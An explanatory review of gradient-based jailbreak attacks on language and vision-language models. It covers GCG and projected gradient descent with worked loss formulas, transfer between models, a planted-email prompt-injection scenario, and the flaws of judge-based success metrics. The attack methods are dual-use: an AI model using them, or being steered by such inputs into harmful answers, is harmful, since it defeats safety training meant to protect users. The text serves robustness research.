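# Gradient-based attacks that make AI models more likely to give harmful answers, and whether they transfer between models

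## What are adversarial perturbations, and what do white-box and black-box mean?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, found by optimisation, that makes a machine-learning model behave as an attacker wants. Researchers first studied these changes in image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "school bus" to a picture. A change too faint for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. The same mathematics applies to chatbots, where the attacker usually wants a jailbreak, which is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The input may be a picture with altered pixels, or a request followed by a string of odd-looking text.

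An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its outputs, and can therefore calculate which changes to an input will help the attack. An attacker with black-box access can at most send inputs and read outputs. Much of the research is about whether an attack built with white-box access to one model also works on another model that the attacker cannot inspect.

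### Tokens, probabilities and refusal

A language model works on tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18. Each token's probability depends on everything before it, including the user's input, so a change to the input shifts the probability of every possible answer.

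A model trained only to continue text makes a poor assistant because it does not reliably follow instructions and it reproduces the toxicity in its training data (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*). Developers therefore add instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the model more likely to produce outputs that human raters prefer. This safety training also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and it can work very well on plain ones. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven openly available models on harmful requests without any attack and counted no harmful answers.

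But a refusal is still only a likely sequence of tokens. Safety training shifts probability from the harmful answer to the refusal, and an attacker can search for inputs that shift it back. Chat software narrows the search somewhat by wrapping each message in markers that show who is speaking. Carlini and colleagues point out that a user can write anything inside a message but cannot change the marker after it, which starts the model's reply.

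### Gradients with respect to the input

A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each number that could change, and each derivative is the rate at which the output changes with that number. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's weights to adjust them, while the training examples stay fixed. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to change the input.

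A toy classifier receives two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. It computes a score s = 4x₁ − 2x₂ and converts the score into a probability of "cat" by the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For the picture (0.3, 0.8), the score is −0.4 and the probability is 40%. The gradient of the score with respect to the weights is (0.3, 0.8), the same as the picture, and a developer would use it to adjust the weights 4 and −2. The gradient with respect to the input is (4, −2), so brightening the first pixel raises the score and brightening the second lowers it. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.1 therefore brightens the first and darkens the second. The new picture is (0.4, 0.7), its score is 0.2, and the probability of "cat" is 55%. Brightening both pixels by 0.1 would have raised the probability to only 45%.

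In a real network, the output depends on the input through many layers. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the weight gradients in training, can also compute the input gradient. Text is harder to perturb because a word can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.1. Methods such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) therefore use the gradient only as a guide to which tokens to replace.

### Discovery in image classifiers

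Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a classifier return a wrong label they had chosen. They found a hard-to-see change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and called the altered inputs adversarial examples. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, then a leading image network, labelled all the altered versions "ostrich". Random noise was far less effective. A network still classified about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly after noise had made them hardly readable.

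*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation for why tiny changes can have a large effect. In a linear model like the toy above, with n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction that raises the score raises it by ε × m × n. The total therefore grows with the number of inputs, even if each one barely changes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the average weight size is 0.01 and each number moves by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, the score moves by about 5.9, which is enough to take a probability from 5% to 95%. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions to the score mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough for the same arithmetic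 to apply. Their fast gradient sign method changes each pixel by ε in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Later attacks, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), take many smaller steps.

More surprisingly, an adversarial example often worked on classifiers other than the one it was made for. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Examples built for one network fooled a differently shaped network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, and a network trained on the other half 5.9% of the time. Noise of similar strength produced error rates between 2% and 3%. When they enlarged the perturbations by more than half, the success rates of the adversarial examples rose to 98% and 43%, while equally strong noise still produced error rates under 3%.

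An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model it was not optimised against. The surrogate model supplies the gradients, and the attacker then tries the finished attack on the target model. Even among image classifiers, attacks often fail to transfer. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran a many-step version of the sign method on 1,000 pictures, with a network called ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the pictures. It fooled VGG-16, an older network of a related design, on 36.5%, and ViT, which has a different architecture, on 7.5%. GRA, a newer method designed for transfer, fooled VGG-16 on 84.6% and ViT on 46.3%.

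### How a picture enters a language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. The adapter-style design joins separately trained parts, and *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example. A vision encoder with about 400 million parameters turns the picture into a list of vectors, one for each small patch. A projector with 50 million parameters converts each vector into a form that the language model, which has 743 billion parameters, can use. Any language model begins by turning each token into a vector, called its embedding. The projector's vectors go into the same sequence as the embeddings of the user's question, and the language model processes both in the same way.

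The projector can be even simpler, as in LLaVA, an influential early model that used a single matrix (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The widely used Qwen 2.5 VL models have the same overall structure, with a small neural network as the projector, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

Images are attractive to attackers because every step from pixel to next-token probability is continuous, so an attacker can compute the gradient of an answer's probability with respect to the pixels. An image can also give the language model vectors unlike those of any typed word. In Lee and colleagues' model, the average image vector and the average text vector were almost perpendicular on entering the language model, with a cosine similarity of 0.02.

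*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) uses "early-fusion" for models that instead turn images into tokens. Developers train these models from scratch on images and text together. According to *MoMa* (2024), Meta's Chameleon turns a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 tokens, drawn from 8,192 image tokens in a vocabulary of 65,536 that also covers text.

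Turning a picture into tokens involves rounding. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) describes how an encoder computes a list of vectors and the tokeniser replaces each one with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. If the codebook held only the numbers 0 and 1, then 0.30 and 0.31 would both become 0, so a small change to the picture would usually change nothing after this step. The derivative of the rounding step is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the gradient never reaches the pixels. Rando and colleagues got round this by training a small network as a smooth substitute for the rounding step. Rounding by itself gives little protection. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked a classifier built on one such tokeniser, changing each pixel by at most 2/255, its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs,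 fell from 67.3% to zero.

Papers label these models inconsistently. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reserves "early fusion" for models with no separate encoder, while *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) applies the term to LLaVA. Designs are also changing. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes recent work on models without encoders and on representing images as discrete tokens. For an attacker, the important difference is whether there is a rounding step between the pixels and the language model.

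### Levels of access

Between holding the weights and having no contact with the model at all, there are intermediate levels.

| Access to the target model | What the attacker learns | Kind of attack this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The gradient for any input | Direct optimisation by gradient |
| Output probabilities | How much each attempt raised or lowered the chance of the desired answer | Search guided by scores |
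| Text replies only | What the model answered | Search guided by replies |
| No queries | Nothing until the finished attack is used | Transfer from a surrogate |

Wang and colleagues classify any access that doesn't include the weights as black-box. Park and colleagues treat access to token probabilities as a separate "gray-box" level. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

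The provider of a closed model decides how much its users see. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI interface that returned only the probability of the most likely token. The interface also let users make chosen tokens more likely, so they could recover the probabilities of other tokens through repeated queries. Other providers release no probabilities, which makes attacks harder. In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025), attacks succeeded substantially more often on every model tested when probabilities were available.

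Without the weights, an attacker has two main routes. A query attack sends the target many slightly different inputs and keeps the changes that help. It needs no other model, but the provider can count and limit the queries. A transfer attack does all its optimisation on a surrogate, typically a model whose weights anyone can download, and then submits the result to the target. This is still called a black-box attack because the gradients come from the surrogate and the attacker cannot see inside the target. An attacker can also combine the two routes. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) notes that signals from a local model can reduce the number of queries an attack needs.

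### Universality and transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties that reports of "general" jailbreaks often conflate. A universal attack is one perturbation that works for many different requests. A transferable attack works on models other than those it was optimised against. An attack can have either property without the other. The altered digits of 2013 sometimes transferred, but each perturbation was made for a single picture. In contrast, Schaeffer and colleagues found that an image optimised against one VLM made that VLM give harmful answers to varied requests but had little or no effect on other VLMs.

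Chameleon shows the same gap. Rando and colleagues optimised one image on ten requests, using the 7-billion-parameter version. On 80 other requests, the image produced harmful answers 72.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% with no attack. On the 30-billion-parameter version, the rate was zero. Some of that drop may come from the smooth stand-in for the tokeniser, because images made with it for single requests also failed on the smaller model once the real tokeniser was back in place. But images made with a different stand-in kept about two-thirds of their effect through the real tokeniser, and they also produced no harmful answers on the larger model.

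### Who the attacker is

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the first, a malicious user wants a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. This user writes the request, supplies the perturbation and reads the answer, so there is no other person to deceive, and the picture can look like static and the added text like gibberish. Rando and colleagues assume such an attacker, so they put no limit on how much the image may be distorted. A provider's automated filters may still catch a strange input, but making the perturbation invisible to people doesn't by itself prevent that.

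In the second setting, the user is honest and the attacker is a third party who plants an input for someone else's model to process. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads and writes a person's emails. A hostile message could make it send private mail to the attacker. Stealth matters here because the user might look at the message or the attached picture and delete it, so a small perturbation bound, the limit on how much any pixel may change, has a practical purpose. The third party also has constraints that a malicious user doesn't face. Someone else chooses the request that accompanies the planted input, so the perturbation has to work across many possible requests, and the attacker may not get a reply that shows an attempt failed.

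## What does the attack optimise, and how is success measured?

To compute a gradient, an attacker must first choose a number to minimise, which researchers call the loss. In most attacks on language models, the loss measures how unlikely the model is to produce a target text that the attacker has chosen. A small loss doesn't guarantee a harmful reply, so researchers score the replies separately.

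### The loss

The loss is the negative logarithm of the target text's probability, given the input. Because the tokens' probabilities multiply, the loss is a sum with one term per token:

loss = −log p(token 1 | input) − log p(token 2 | input, token 1) − log p(token 3 | input, tokens 1 and 2) − …

Suppose a chatbot nearly always answers requests for limericks with "Sorry". An attacker picks the three-token target "Here is one". The model gives "Here" a probability of 0.001, "is" a probability of 0.6 after "Here", and "one" a probability of 0.9 after "Here is". The whole target has a probability of 0.00054, and its loss, using natural logarithms, is about 7.52. The attacker then changes the input until the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, which raises the target's probability to about 0.51 and lowers its loss to about 0.67. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first token,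 whose contribution to the loss fell from 6.9 to 0.5.

The model computes each term as though the earlier target tokens were already in its reply. The average loss can therefore be low even when the target's beginning is improbable. If the first of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.001 and the other 19 have 0.99 each, the average loss per token is only 0.35, but the chatbot will almost never begin its reply with that first token.

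### Why the opening is often enough, and when it fails

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used this loss with a short target, an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and left the rest of the reply open. They reasoned that a model that has begun to comply will most likely continue with the forbidden content. The limerick bot shows why this is plausible. Its refusal is concentrated in the first token, and once "Here" is in place, the following words are already likely.

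"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" gives two reasons for not using a complete harmful answer as the target. A request has many possible answers, and the one the attacker writes may be unlikely for that model. A complete answer also fits only one request, while the aim was a suffix that worked for many. A single-token target such as "Sure" would be too short, at least for text attacks, because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would make that token very likely without producing anything harmful. Restating the request in the target guards against this. On Vicuna, an open chatbot, the attack produced harmful behaviour for 99 of 100 requests. In a stricter test, where the model had to output a given harmful string exactly, it succeeded on 88 of 100.

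But the probability of an opening is the combined probability of every reply that starts that way, including useless ones. The limerick bot could answer "Here is one reason I don't write limericks", and the loss would be just as low. *PrisonBreak* (2024), which attacks a model by altering its weights instead of its input, calls this switch from compliance to refusal "backtracking". It also describes the opposite failure, in which the model fits the affirmative words so closely that it repeats them and produces nonsense.

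In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran GCG with the usual target, an affirmative opening, on four open models. They counted a reply as a success only if it was complete, on topic and realistic. With a 20-token suffix, the attack succeeded on 13.0% of requests to Llama-2 and 11.2% of requests to the newer Gemma-2. Llama-2 refused 72.3% of requests outright. Gemma-2 refused only 4.0% outright, but 84.8% of its replies were incomplete or unfaithful to the request, often after an affirmative start.

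A better search algorithm would not have solved this problem. Zhu and colleagues also wrote the affirmative opening directly into the model's reply, which is equivalent to the attack reaching a loss of zero, and let the model continue. Outright refusals disappeared, but incomplete and unfaithful replies remained so common that the success rate was not much higher. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers had trained the newer models to recover from familiar openings.

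The standard opening can also be hard to get from a model. Llama-3 usually starts with "Here" rather than "Sure", and changing the target to match lowered the final loss and raised the success rate. Zhu and colleagues then selected openings for each model and request, preferring ones that the model was already fairly likely to produce and that tended to lead to full answers. With a 40-token suffix, success on Llama-3 rose from 16.4% to about 70%, according to their own judge. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) replaces the target during the attack, drawing candidates from replies the model is currently likely to give.

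### Other choices of target

An attacker can also leave the harmful request out of the optimisation. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) collected 66 derogatory sentences and optimised an image to make a VLM likely to produce them. The loss is the sum of the sentences' negative log-probabilities given the image alone. The attacker then submits a harmful request with the finished image. The image also made MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM, more likely to follow harmful instructions unrelated to the 66 sentences. Qi and colleagues compare the method to prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a task by optimising its input without changing its weights.

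This loss rewards general hostility, and an image can score well on it without making the model answer anything. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method on a newer VLM, Qwen2-VL, with full access to its weights. The model gave harmful answers to 18.41% of requests with no attack and to 0.95% with the image. The paper does not explain the drop, but one would expect it if the image pushed the model towards insults and away from the question.

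Schaeffer and colleagues used pairs of harmful requests and full answers, and summed the loss over all the pairs and all the attacked models. This loss falls when an image makes the model answer the particular request and continue the answer past the first sentence. They tried three sets of pairs: one in which every answer began with "Sure", one from a dataset of human preferences between replies, and one in which language models wrote both the requests and the answers.

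When the target is a full answer, the loss also penalises good answers that are worded differently, and it gives little weight to the start of the reply. Suppose a 200-token answer has a first token with a probability of 0.001 and 199 other tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The total loss is about 145. The first token may decide whether the model refuses, but raising its probability to 0.6 reduces the loss by only 6.4.

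Cui and colleagues optimise for closeness in meaning to the target instead of matching its exact tokens. At each position in the reply, they average the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary, weighting each by the token's predicted probability. The loss is one minus the cosine similarity between this average and the embedding of the target.

A toy vocabulary shows how an exact-token loss differs from a loss based on meaning. Let "Sure" have the embedding (1, 0), "Certainly" (0.9, 0.4) and "Sorry" (−1, 0), with "Sure" as the target. One model assigns the three tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and another assigns 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The exact-token loss is 2.30 for both models, because both give "Sure" a probability of 0.1. The loss based on meaning is about 0.09 for the first model, which is likely to comply, and about 2.00 for the second, which is likely to refuse.

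The full method compares each position with a weighted mixture of the current and later target tokens, and a temperature setting controls how widely the weights spread. At a temperature of zero, the attack made the model produce "Sure" with near certainty. At a moderate temperature, some probability moved to tokens such as "1", which can start a numbered list. When the temperature was too high, the most likely first token was a comma, which is easy to produce and appears later in the target text. This loss can therefore also reward useless output. When Cui and colleagues restored the exact-token loss and changed nothing else, success on the attacked model fell from 81.59% to 72.38%, and transfer to other models also fell.

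### Ways of scoring a reply

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the model's answer as harmful. The judge can be a person, a simple rule or another model.

The simplest method is to search the reply for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and count any reply without one as a success, even gibberish. Toxicity classifiers and moderation services detect offensive or dangerous content. They suit an attack like that of Qi and colleagues, who evaluated it with a toxicity benchmark and manual inspection, but a polite and accurate set of harmful instructions may contain no toxic language. Judge models assess the request and the reply together. Some are classifiers trained for the purpose, such as the one released with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and others are ordinary chatbots given grading instructions.

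A yes-or-no verdict treats a vague answer and a detailed one alike. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed a graded score instead. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

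where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply that doesn't refuse and gets 2 for specificity and 4 for being convincing scores (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.5. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing reply with no useful content.

To compare scoring methods, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak. They took the median rating for each reply and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1.

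| Method | Average difference from the human score | Average size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 with instructions to rate harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.26 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 |
| StrongREJECT with written instructions | +0.01 | 0.08 |

The moderation service looks more accurate here than it was, because many of the replies were harmless and it rarely flagged those. On replies that people had scored above zero, its average error was 0.76. The search for refusal phrases tended to rank jailbreak methods in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.39 against human ratings.

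Souly and colleagues traced part of the overestimate to a side effect of jailbreaks, which can make a model's answers worse. They applied 37 methods to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, so that refusals would not affect the results. The methods that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions. Garbling a request, for example, may get past a refusal but leave the model less able to answer, and a search for refusal phrases would miss that loss of ability.

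The same reply can therefore pass one measure and fail another. Zhu and colleagues describe a reply that introduced a tutorial and then stopped. The HarmBench classifier and the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark both marked it unsafe, while StrongREJECT scored it 0.13. In another reply, the model sarcastically reinterpreted the request as a gardening question and gave advice about seeds. StrongREJECT scored it 0.93, presumably because it was detailed and confident, and only Zhu and colleagues' own judge marked it safe.

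The gap also appears in averages. When Cui and colleagues attacked Qwen2-VL with requests from AdvBench, a common set of harmful instructions, the HarmBench classifier counted 72.69% of the replies as harmful, but their average StrongREJECT score was 0.45. Under the classifier's instructions, a clear attempt counts even if, for example, the resulting code contains errors, whereas StrongREJECT requires the content to be convincing. Neither measure shows that an answer would be useful in practice. Zhu and colleagues note that none of the models they jailbroke gave materially harmful information beyond what is already on the internet.

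### How well judges agree with people

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) used a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters as its judge. A research assistant checked 2,000 of the judge's verdicts, and the paper reports 98.65% agreement between the two. The sample contained 557 replies labelled as jailbroken and 1,443 labelled as not. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared six judges on 100 replies, about half of them jailbreaks. GPT-4 did best, agreeing with the majority of three experts on 88% of the replies. Agreement among the experts was 95%.

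*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results, based on 6,642 human labels. One judge's score for separating harmful from harmless replies by Llama 3.1 ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But people labelled only replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and left mostly borderline replies and false alarms. The two results don't contradict each other, because Ball and colleagues' sample included replies that their judge had cleared. A judge can be right about nearly all replies and still be unreliable about the ones it flags, which are the ones counted as successes.

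*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) distinguishes between harmful replies that a judge misses and harmless replies that it flags. On 596 replies with human labels, the HarmBench classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful ones, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three small chatbots given grading instructions caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. Gao did not tune those instructions, so better wording might have helped.

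Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for what such errors do to a success rate. If a is the true rate, t the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, then

expected measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless replies as harmful. At that rate, an attack that truly succeeded on 5% of requests would appear to succeed on about 20%. Gao recommends multiplying the measured rate by the share of flagged replies that are harmful, here 0.835, but that would only lower the estimate to about 17%. The correction works when the labelled replies come from the same experiment, because false alarms make up more of the flagged replies when true successes are rarer. Zhu and colleagues found this kind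 of overestimate on Gemma-2, where existing judges reported success rates of up to nearly 40% and people found 10%.

Judge errors also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give a worked example in which two models each give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are still 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

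The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely the judge is to mistake at least one harmless reply for a harmful one. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent attempts is 63%. Schwinn and colleagues tested Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request with random changes to the spelling. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before they corrected for the judge's errors and the lowest afterwards.

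### The no-attack rate

A model may give harmful answers without any attack. The share of requests for which it does so is the no-attack rate, and only an increase above that rate can be an effect of the attack. Cui and colleagues tested their attack on SafeBench, another set of harmful requests, after removing legal, financial and health advice because models differ on whether those requests are harmful. With no attack, the open model LLaVA-v1.6 gave harmful answers to 80.32% of the remaining requests. The attack raised this to 88.25%, a gain of about 8 percentage points. On Qwen2-VL, the model they had optimised against, the attack raised the rate from 18.41% to 81.59%, a gain of about 63 points. The final rates are similar even though the gains are very different. The small gain on LLaVA doesn't prove that the attack was weak there, since it could have added at most 20 points. Both the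 no-attack rate and the rate under attack are therefore worth reporting.

Their attack also adds fixed wording to each request, so isolating the image's effect requires a second baseline with that wording and no adversarial image. With the wording alone, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 92.06% of the requests, more than with the wording and the image together. Qwen2-VL did so for only 15.87%, so the image caused nearly all of the effect on that model.

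High no-attack rates have several causes. Cui and colleagues attribute LLaVA's high rate to weak safety training in its language model. In other cases, the requests are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks, in which no-attack rates ranged from 31% to 52%. Some were for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

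False alarms by the judge raise the no-attack rate as well, and subtraction helps to remove them. If the judge makes the same errors with and without the attack, the formula above gives

attacked rate − no-attack rate = (t − f) × (true attacked rate − true no-attack rate)

The false alarms cancel, so an attack that does nothing has an expected gain of zero. The remaining factor, t − f, reduces the measured gain to about 81% of its true size with Gao's figures. However, adversarial inputs can produce odd, disjointed replies that the judge misclassifies more often than ordinary ones, and subtraction can't correct for these extra errors.

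The no-attack baseline must also allow as many tries as the attack. The earlier comparison reported a no-attack rate of 31% for a Llama 2 model, based on one reply per request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model the same plain requests 50 times each, with a setting that made its replies more random. They counted a request as successful if any reply was harmful, and the rate rose to 83%. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison scored 88%, with about 50 tries per request and a slightly different judge.

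Ball and colleagues handle the baseline differently. They exclude requests that succeed without a suffix from their transfer charts. Each remaining success is therefore on a request that failed when they tested it without a suffix, though if the model's answers vary between runs, the request might have succeeded without one on another try.

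## How are images perturbed?

Most image attacks on VLMs use projected gradient descent (PGD), a method developed for image classifiers. The attacker starts from a picture, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the target text more likely, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD arguably the most widely used attack of its kind, and researchers routinely use it to test defences.

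### The steps of projected gradient descent

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, into a loop of small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that this loop is essentially projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimising under constraints. They also ran it from many random starting points. For an attacker with a target text, the formula is

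xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ)) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps and L is the loss, which is low when the target text is likely. The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels, α is the step size, and Π returns the picture to the allowed region. Each round has five parts:

1. **Forward pass.** The attacker runs the model on the picture, the request and the target text, and computes the loss.
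2. **Gradient.** Backpropagation carries the derivative of the loss back through the language model, the projector and the vision encoder to the pixels.
3. **Signed step.** Each colour value moves by α, up if its derivative is negative and down if it is positive.
4. **Projection.** Any value more than ε away from its original value returns to the nearest value within ε.
5. **Clipping.** Any value below 0 or above 255 returns to the nearest valid value.

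The signed step ignores the size of each derivative, which suits a limit that applies to each pixel separately. In the two-pixel toy classifier, the first pixel mattered twice as much as the second, but the attacker still did best by moving both as far as the limit allowed.

The minus sign depends on the goal. Mądry and colleagues write a plus, because their attacker wants to raise the loss on the correct label. Kurakin and colleagues give both versions, and subtract when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. They also combine projection and clipping in one expression. If x is a pixel's original value and x′ is its value after the signed step, then

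new value = min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′))

Suppose a pixel starts at 250, with ε = 6 and α = 4. The perturbation bound allows values from 244 to 256, but no pixel can exceed 255. The derivatives below are invented.

| Step | Value before | Derivative of the loss | After the signed step | After projection and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | −0.020 | 254 | 254 |
| 2 | 254 | −0.008 | 258 | 255 |
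| 3 | 255 | +0.003 | 251 | 251 |
| 4 | 251 | +0.011 | 247 | 247 |
| 5 | 247 | +0.006 | 243 | 244 |

The derivative changes sign after the second step because the attacker recomputes it for each new picture, in which all the other pixels have changed too. A single-step attack with the same bound would have used only the first derivative and left this pixel at 255. PGD ends at 244, below the original value.

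*JaiLIP* (2025) keeps pixels within range by using a change of variable based on the hyperbolic tangent instead of clipping. If a pixel's brightness is (1 + tanh w)/2, for example, it lies between 0 and 1 for any w, so the attacker can adjust w freely. The attack also adds the squared difference from the original picture to the loss, which discourages large changes. JaiLIP produced more toxic output than earlier methods on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, both early VLMs.

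### Many solutions, similar losses

A search that follows the gradient can get stuck in a poor local minimum, where every small change raises the loss even though a much better picture exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested for this on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. For each of several pictures, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the perturbation bound. The runs ended at very different perturbations, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

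Separate runs against a VLM can also reach different solutions. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran PGD for 1,000 steps from random starting points and obtained two different jailbreak images for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. They then blended the two images in 21 evenly spaced proportions. Only 12 of the blends jailbroke the model, and the loss rose to 5.26 near the halfway point.

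Next, they used PGD to find a curved path between the same two images. Along this path the loss never exceeded 0.0001, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.99% for the target text, and all 21 sampled images worked. At least for this pair, the successful images form a connected region. An attacker could draw many different images from it, so a filter that recognises one known jailbreak image would be of limited use.

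### The first attacks on safety-trained models

Two groups applied PGD to VLMs in 2023, with different goals. Qi and colleagues wanted one image that would make a model generally more willing to cause harm. They used 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race or humanity as a whole, which came from LLaMA-1, a model without safety training. At each of 5,000 steps, they computed the loss on eight of these sentences and moved every colour value in the image by 1/255.

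They then gave MiniGPT-4 the finished image with each of 40 harmful requests, sampled ten replies per request, and judged by hand which were harmful. The table shows the share they judged harmful when the perturbation was unbounded, along with a text attack they ran for comparison.

| Kind of request | Ordinary image | Adversarial image | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
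| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The image was optimised using only insults, yet it raised the rate of harmful answers by 42 points on disinformation and 34 points on violence and crime, so it did more than make the model repeat those insults. But MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, since it already gave harmful answers to about half the requests in those two categories. On 1,000 further requests, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 23.2% of replies with the image and 9.4% without it, though the service misses many harmful replies.

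Qi and colleagues explain the wider effect by treating the image as a tuned prompt. Prompt tuning can work from a few examples and can rival retraining the model. MiniGPT-4 converts an image into 32 vectors and places them before the user's text, so changing the pixels also tunes part of the model's prompt. On this account, the 66 sentences are the examples, and the model generalises from them to a harmful way of answering. Cui and colleagues failed with the same method on Qwen2-VL, so the analogy doesn't guarantee such a broad effect.

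The method worked on a model with stronger safety training. Qi and colleagues built a version of LLaVA on Llama-2, whose developers had used reinforcement learning from human feedback. When they tested it on 1,225 opening passages chosen because they tend to prompt toxic continuations, the share of toxic outputs rose from 9.2% to 52.3%. The share rose from 34.8% to 67.2% on MiniGPT-4, and from 34.2% to 61.3% on InstructBLIP, another early VLM. Each increase is for the most effective of four images made with different perturbation bounds.

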